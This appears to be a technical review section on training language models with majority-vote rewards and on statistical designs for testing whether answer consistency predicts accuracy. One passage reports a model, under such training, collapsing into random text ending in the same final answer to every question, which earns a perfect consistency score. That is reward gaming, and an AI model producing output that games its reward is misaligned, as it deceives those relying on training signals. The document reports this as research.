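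The method needs no correct answers to build its pairs, but Prasad and colleagues used labelled questions to set the cutoff and to decide when to stop training. On MATH, raising the cutoff from 10% to 70% of the votes widened the accuracy gap between preferred and rejected solutions from 18 to 68 points, but cut the number of pairs from 6,700 to about 700. After one round of training, accuracy was highest with a cutoff of 50%. With a cutoff of 70%, accuracy was 14.8%, hardly better than before training.

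### The majority answer as a reward

In 2025 researchers began to use the majority answer in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without the correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer serves as the label. Training uses 32 of these responses, each scored 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The next round repeats the vote with the updated model.

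| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0% | 55.8 → 83.2% | 33.2 → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7% | 82.3 → 89.3% | 48.1 → 53.0% |

The gains were large in maths and small on GPQA, where one model got slightly worse. The gains were also smaller on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

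Part of this gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the 1.5B model got only 26% of the easiest problems right, compared with 36% at the middle level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and many probably reached the limit without giving an answer. Training cut the average to 624 tokens.

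Zuo and colleagues also ask why training works when the label is often wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match the wrong label either, so they correctly scored 0. The 92% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because when the label is wrong, only wrong answers can score 1, and training makes those answers more likely.

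### Agreement rises and accuracy collapses

Longer training can destroy the gains. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used nearly the same reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but tested the model on competition problems outside the training set. With two of their three training sets, the model at its peak did about as well as one trained on the correct answers.

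The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy on the test problems at first rose as fast as it did when training with correct labels, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, and then collapsed. At the same point, agreement with the majority answer rose sharply. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns a perfect score because the reward depends only on whether the samples' final answers match. Training on the MATH set led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

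Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. Stopping early worked, and a labelled sample of 1% of the training data was enough to decide when to stop. Taking all the labels from the original model also kept training stable, since the labels no longer changed with the model's answers. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. Selecting those problems by majority share, which needs no labelled data, worked about as well as selecting them by the model's true success rate.

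He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, saw the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller and newer model. They varied the temperature, the number of samples and other settings, and tried four other rewards based on the model's own confidence. Nearly every version eventually got worse, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps. Training set size made the biggest difference. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for all 600 steps, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Small sets changed the model much less overall, perhaps because the model could settle on an answer to each problem without adopting a general habit.

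### Is the majority right at the start?

If each question is considered separately, the outcome depends on whether the right answer is the most common one before training. He and colleagues show why. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous model. A full round of training would lead to a new probability $p'$ with

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

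With $\beta=1$, an answer with a starting probability of 0.6 would rise to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 in three rounds. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The equation doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so as long as the majority answer doesn't change, its probability approaches 1 even if it is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* had reached a similar result in 2025.

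On this account, a model whose majority answer is right on 70 of 100 questions at the start ends with 70% accuracy, and one that starts with 30 right ends with 30%, just as when the temperature falls to zero. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that without outside labels, you generally can't tell which questions have a wrong majority.

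Experiments on single questions mostly fit this account. He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding responses to which the model assigned high probability. In 22 cases, training only made the model's most likely answer more likely. In the other three, the most likely answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

But several models' single answers have become more accurate than their original majority vote, which couldn't happen if training only strengthened existing majorities. After two rounds, Llama 3 8B's single answers on GSM8K were right 63.9% of the time, against 51.8% for its original vote. Zuo and colleagues also found that single answers overtook the original vote on every test where they compared the two. Training on some questions must therefore change the model's answers to others.

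Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this effect in Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained the model on one set of problems and tested it on another. The test set included 66 hard problems where the model's majority answer was initially wrong. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Of the hard problems where the majority answer was initially right, it became wrong on only 4.4%.

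Their explanation is that every training step uses hundreds of questions at once to adjust the same parameters. At typical batch sizes, a question contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels do little harm if they push the model in different directions, because their effects cancel while those of right labels add up.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct labels in two ways and compared the direction of the resulting update with that of the uncorrupted one, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite). When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the result was about 1. When they flipped the same share according to response length, it was 0.29, and when they flipped about 30% this way, it was −0.13. So the damage depends more on whether the errors have something in common than on how many labels are wrong. Giving the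 same final answer to every question is an extreme case of a shared error, which may be why the collapse is so complete once it starts.

Cancelling errors didn't make majority labels as good as correct ones, though. The table shows the gains on all of MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| Source of the labels | Gain in single answers | Gain in the majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
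| Correct answer | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Majority labels produced about 90% of the improvement in single answers but only a quarter of the improvement in the vote. The model mostly learned to give, on the first try, an answer it would already have reached by voting. These runs were much shorter than the ones that collapsed, and all used the same model. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

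Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that self-generated rewards helped Qwen models in maths and science but not on graph problems, while Llama models failed to generalize in any of the three areas. The difference probably comes from what the models had learned earlier, since a small Llama model did improve after further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning.

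Training with majority rewards can also turn a correct majority answer into a wrong one. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions through this training in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Across three models, they report that performance fell on 21.6% of questions, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. For Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, they report that performance fell on 53.8% of questions, by an average of 63 points.

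Those last figures are inconsistent with the model's overall results. Losses of that size would lower average accuracy by about 34 points, and no other group of questions gained enough to offset this, yet overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two sets of figures must come from different measurements of accuracy. Lin and colleagues also show the right answer gradually disappearing from the vote on questions that ended up wrong, but selecting questions for that outcome guarantees some decline. Their data make it plausible that accuracy fell on particular questions while the average rose, but don't reliably show how common such losses are.

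### Ranking models and trusting answers after such training

These experiments show that making a model more consistent doesn't by itself make it more accurate. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on DAPO, its consistency and accuracy rose together at first, but the late versions were the most consistent and the least accurate. Accuracy can also rise without consistency. In Ding's GPQA comparison, asking GPT-4.1 mini for step-by-step reasoning made it more accurate but no more consistent. Training a model to be consistent could therefore mislead a bank that chooses models by consistency, just as lowering the temperature could. But because each experiment compares a model with earlier versions of itself, none of them tests whether the more consistent of several ordinarily trained models is usually the more accurate.

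Results from the models before training give some support to the item-level claim. Prasad and colleagues got more reliable training pairs from larger majorities, and majority share was a workable guide to which DAPO problems were easy. Training on majority answers then gradually removes this signal. Suppose a trained model gives the same answer every time to each of 100 questions and gets 70 right. It has no inconsistent answers left to check, and a majority-share cutoff chosen before training would accept all 100 answers, including the 30 errors.

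## Which evaluation design tests which claim

How to set up a test depends on the decision it is meant to inform. The table lists four questions about consistency and what a study needs in order to answer each.

| Question | What to compare | Data needed | Estimate to report | Commonest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | Models' averages | Many models, with the same questions and settings | Model-level correlation, with an interval based on the number of models | Counting every model-benchmark score as a separate model |
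| Which of this model's answers can I trust? | Questions put to one model | Repeated samples on labelled questions like those in real use | Share right among consistent answers and among inconsistent ones | Pooling several models |
| Does consistency add anything beyond difficulty? | Different models on the same question | Many models per question | Effect of being more consistent than the model's and the question's averages predict | Relying on a rough measure of difficulty |
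| Does raising consistency help? | One model before and after the change | Labelled questions that played no part in the change | Change in single-answer accuracy and in majority correctness | Inferring the effect from a correlation |

All four need labelled questions. A bank without labels can rely on consistency only if someone else has already tested it on similar questions with known answers.

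### Estimating both levels at once

One dataset is enough to answer every question in the table except whether raising consistency helps. It would be a larger version of the Alder, Birch and Cedar table, with dozens of models, several hundred shared questions and at least ten samples per cell. Every model should get the same prompts, temperature and token limit.

Lowering the temperature to get cleaner results would remove the variation that the study is meant to measure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that it can also make accuracy scores noisier. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over a set of true-or-false questions. Lowering the temperature to 0 turns every chance into either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

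Measuring accuracy takes few samples per question. In the same example at temperature 1, taking two samples instead of one cuts the variance of the model's average score by a third, taking four cuts it by half, and no number of samples cuts it by more than two thirds. Measuring consistency takes more samples, because with five, a single changed answer can move the majority share by 0.2.

Let $y_{mq}$ be the majority correctness of model $m$ on question $q$, $c_{mq}$ its consistency there, and $\bar c_m$ its average consistency. The simplest regression that keeps the two claims apart is

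$$y_{mq}=\beta_0+\beta_B\,\bar c_m+\beta_W\,(c_{mq}-\bar c_m)+u_m+\varepsilon_{mq}.$$

The term $u_m$ is how much more or less accurate a model is than its consistency predicts, and $\varepsilon_{mq}$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_B$ compares models, and $\beta_W$ compares questions within one model. For Alder, Birch and Cedar, $\beta_B$ is 0.56 and $\beta_W$ is 0.58. A model that is ten points more consistent on average is 5.6 points more accurate by majority vote. When a model is ten points more consistent than usual on a question, its majority answer is 5.8 points more likely to be right.

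The two coefficients are close in this example, but they can differ. *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering* (Bell, Jones and Fairbrother, 2017) gives an example from schools. More able pupils rate their own academic ability higher, but among equally able pupils, those with more able classmates rate theirs lower. A regression with a single coefficient for ability would force the two effects to be equal and get both wrong.

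A common variant of the equation replaces the deviation with $c_{mq}$ and keeps $\bar c_m$. The coefficient on $\bar c_m$ then becomes $\beta_B-\beta_W$, which is −0.02 in the example. Someone who mistook this coefficient for the between-model slope, which is 0.56, would conclude that more consistent models are no more accurate.

Leaving $\bar c_m$ out altogether gives a mixture of the two slopes. He, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed or Random Effects*, a paper on medical statistics, give its composition for a regression in which each group has a random intercept (an intercept treated as a draw from a bell curve). With models as the groups and $Q$ questions per model,

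$$\text{slope}=\beta_W+\lambda(\beta_B-\beta_W),\qquad \lambda=\frac{(1-\eta)\,\tau}{(1-\eta)+Q\,\eta\,(1-\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is the fraction of the variance in consistency that lies between models and $\eta$ is the same fraction for the unexplained variance in correctness. If $\tau$ is 0.2, $\eta$ is 0.1 and there are 100 questions, $\lambda$ is 0.02. The slope then says almost nothing about which model is better, however many models are in the study. In an ordinary pooled regression with no model intercepts, $\lambda$ would be 0.2. Model fixed effects, which Mancoridis and Hitzig used, make it exactly zero.

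### Adding question effects

The coefficient $\beta_W$ can't show whether consistency adds anything beyond difficulty, because it compares easy questions with hard ones. The same problem arises in psychology when every participant responds to the same set of stimuli. *Disaggregating level-specific effects in cross-classified multilevel models* warns that one slope can then blend an effect specific to the single observation with a separate effect for each kind of group. The solution is to split the deviation again, using the question's average consistency $\bar c_q$ and the overall average $\bar c$:

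$$y_{mq}=\beta_0+\beta_B\,\bar c_m+\beta_Q\,\bar c_q+\beta_S\,(c_{mq}-\bar c_m-\bar c_q+\bar c)+u_m+v_q+\varepsilon_{mq}.$$

The new term $v_q$ allows for questions that are easier or harder than expected from their average consistency. The three coefficients correspond to the three parts of the pooled covariance.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value for Alder, Birch and Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_B$ | Are models that are more consistent on average also more accurate? | 0.56 |
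| $\beta_Q$ | Do models do better on questions that models in general answer consistently? | 2.00 |
| $\beta_S$ | Is a model more often right where it is unusually consistent for that model and that question? | −0.92 |

The $\beta_W$ of 0.58 is an average of 2.00 and −0.92, weighted by each part's share of the variance in consistency. As in the covariance split, the positive link within these models comes only from shared difficulty.

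Fitting a separate fixed intercept for every model and every question gives the same $\beta_S$ without a separate difficulty score. A difficulty score used as a control should leave out the model under study, as Bao and colleagues' does. With fixed intercepts, including the model's own result in the question's average doesn't change the slope, because it shrinks the deviations in consistency and in correctness by the same factor.

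The equations are linear to keep them readable, but researchers usually model the log odds for right-or-wrong outcomes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) uses log odds to analyze the accuracy of 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, its estimates of question difficulty were only weakly related to the labels the question writers had assigned, which is a reason to prefer question effects to such labels.

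Evaluators also have to choose whether to treat the models as a sample. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions and prompts as random draws but models as fixed, because people choose models deliberately and don't usually want to generalize to others. That is reasonable for comparing particular models. But the claim that more consistent models are more accurate is about models in general, so a test of it has to treat the models as a sample too.

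The other choice is whether all models share one slope. *Repeated Measures Correlation*, a 2017 paper by Bakdash and Marusich, describes a single correlation for the relation that individuals share. For the invented models it would be 0.19, although the separate correlations are 0.26 for Alder, −0.33 for Birch and 0.58 for Cedar. A study should also report the separate values, or let the slope vary between models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives similar advice for effects that may differ between sessions or items.

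### What repeated runs reveal about a score

Most published scores come from one run per task. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tested how far such scores hold up on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, completed 87 of the tasks five times each. Sediqin and colleagues split the variance of its scores into a part between tasks, 0.143, and a part between runs of the same task, 0.040:

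$$\frac{0.143}{0.143+0.040}=0.78 .$$

If someone judges how well Sonnet handles a task from a single recorded score, 22% of the variation in such scores comes from which run was saved. Averaging five runs cuts the run-to-run variance from 0.040 to 0.008, which lowers that share to about 5%.

Running each of the 87 tasks five times instead of once lowers the standard error of Sonnet's average score from 2.1 points to 1.0 if only these tasks matter, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. If the tasks are a sample used to estimate accuracy on a larger population of similar tasks, which NIST calls generalized accuracy, the standard error falls only from about 4.6 points to 4.2, because repeats can't make up for having few tasks. Repeats therefore help a great deal in judging single tasks but do little to show which model is better on tasks in general.

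Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 all five times. A single pass could therefore come from a task it passes every time or one it passes only sometimes. Results on most tasks hardly varied, with a median standard deviation of 0.007, but the average was 0.350 for tasks whose results moved between pass, partial credit and fail. Like outcome consistency, this measure of stability does not account for what the agent produced.

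Even five runs aren't enough to establish which tasks are stable. In the runs on 87 tasks, 25% changed category. When Sediqin and colleagues ran 50 of those tasks five more times, they expected about 13 to change category, but 23 did (46%). They conclude that the verdict on a task's stability is also a sample. But the difference is larger than chance would usually produce, so the conditions may also have changed. Spreading repeats over several days would help reveal such changes.

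Repeated sampling can also expose more mistakes on one test than on another with the same average score. The models NIST tested scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and the other about whether logical statements are valid. On the table problems, scores varied less between attempts at the same question and more between questions. When every answer scores 0 or 1, the average determines the total variance, here about 0.14 (0.83 × 0.17), so less variation within questions means more between them. A model's mistakes on the table problems are therefore more likely to recur on every attempt than its mistakes on the logic problems, so repeated sampling is less likely to expose them.

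### Practical traps

Scoring consistency and correctness on the same samples can create a link where none exists. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question in a two-option test, so that no question differs from any other. With five samples per question, the results would be:

| Split of the five samples | Majority answer right |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% |
| 4 to 1 | 77% |
| 3 to 2 | 60% |

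The majority answer from five fresh samples would be correct 68% of the time, whichever row the question was in. The table is accurate for a system that returns the majority vote from the original samples, but it doesn't show that the model is more consistent on some questions because it knows the answers. To test that, researchers can draw ten samples, measure consistency on five and correctness on the other five, then swap the halves and average the results. Using the same samples for both measures causes less distortion as the number of samples grows, so it matters less for Ding's results, where both measures came from the same 50 samples.

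Sediqin and colleagues' data show a related effect. Sonnet's average score fell by 0.31 among recorded passes that changed category on repetition and rose by about 0.5 among recorded failures that did the same. Most of this is automatic, because a pass can change category only if a repeat run is worse, and a failure only if one is better.

Mixing questions with different numbers of options produces another false link between consistency and accuracy. For a model that guesses at random, expected pairwise agreement and expected accuracy are both 0.5 on yes-or-no questions and 0.2 on five-option questions. Over a test with both kinds, its consistency would appear to predict its accuracy. Correcting for chance agreement, as Mancoridis and Hitzig do, gives this model an expected consistency score of zero on both kinds. Analysing each format separately also removes the false link.

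A study needs an explicit rule for scoring unreadable answers. Suppose a model runs out of tokens on four of five samples and answers B on the other. If the software treats a blank as an answer, the majority share is 0.8. If it drops blanks, the share is 1.0, based on one sample. If it treats each blank as matching nothing, as Bao and colleagues do, the share is 0.2. None of these figures describes the model well, so the study should also report how many samples were readable.

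Dropping a few blanks is safe only if they occur at random. In a simulated example, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) deleted 3% of ratings at random, and none of its variance estimates changed by more than 0.001. Real blanks probably cluster on hard problems, where models write more, so dropping them would remove some of the cases that matter most.

Rewording a question can change the right answer. The answer to "How many people attended a session?" might be 30, while the answer to "How many people attended exactly one session?" might be 12. A model that answers both correctly would look inconsistent, and one that ignores the word "exactly" would look consistent, so the error penalizes more accurate models. People should answer a sample of the rewordings without seeing the originals, and the study should drop any rewording whose answer differs from the original's.

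Treating related results as independent makes estimates look too precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives examples from Anthropic models. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model's answers about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. Clustered standard errors, which account for this, were three times as large as ordinary ones, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. For MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, clustered standard errors were nearly twice as large as ordinary ones.

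The same applies to models. Ten models tested on six benchmarks give 60 points. If the correlation is 0.6, treating those points as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.74, which is far too narrow for a claim about models. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, handles repeated measurements with a random effect for each pairing of model and dataset. That works when each pairing has several measurements, which in that study came from different prompt formats. With one point per pairing, a study needs separate effects for models and benchmarks. It could also resample whole models and whole questions, much as Ding resampled participants and questions.

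Ceiling effects can hide a real relation between consistency and accuracy. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that tests that are too easy or too hard are no use for comparing models. On a 1,000-question test, a score of 97% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the order of several models between 97% and 98% is mostly chance. Having few errors also makes estimates within one model imprecise. If a model makes 20 errors and repeats 10 of them in every sample, the 95% interval for the share of its errors that are self-consistent runs from 30% to 70%.

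### How little ten models can tell

Suppose a study of ten models finds a correlation of 0.6 between average consistency and average accuracy. The usual way to get an interval is to convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z=\operatorname{artanh}(0.6)=0.69,\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{10-3}}=0.38 .$$

The 95% interval for $z$ runs from −0.05 to 1.43, which converts to a correlation between −0.05 and 0.89. The true correlation could therefore be anywhere from absent to very strong.

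| Number of models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

Extra questions don't narrow these intervals, because they only make each model's averages more precise. The calculation also assumes that the models are unrelated. If the ten were five pairs of near-identical models, the interval would be about −0.60 to 0.97.

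Sediqin and colleagues' figures show how much one model can change a correlation. In their main study, the correlation between the share of tasks on which an agent was stable and its number of recorded passes was 0.92 over five models. They later added three newer models, and the correlation over all eight is 0.52. Nearly all of the drop comes from Claude Opus 5.5, which had the most passes but was stable on only 62% of tasks. The correlation over the other seven is 0.93.

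With few models, the regression's estimate of how much models differ is also very imprecise. In the simulated example with three models in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the estimated variance between models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A study with so few models can still give good evidence about which of each model's answers to trust, because the quality of that evidence depends mainly on the number of questions.

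### Testing a change to one model

Whether raising consistency helps requires an experiment. The two versions of the model should answer the same new questions, and the analysis should use the difference on each question. Miller gives the standard error of the average difference as

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two versions' scores over questions. Suppose the change raises accuracy by three points and each version's score has a standard error of 1.5. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of 2.1 for the difference, and the gain could easily be chance. With $r=0.8$, the standard error is 0.95 and the gain is clear.

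Pairing reduces the error that comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the randomness in each model's answers remains, and that more samples per question reduce it. Neither step accounts for random variation between training runs. Two versions from one training run test the method only once, however many questions they answer, so a study should repeat the training several times. It should also train a comparison version for the same number of steps without the reward for consistency. Otherwise, a gain from learning to finish answers within the token limit could be mistaken for a benefit of consistency.
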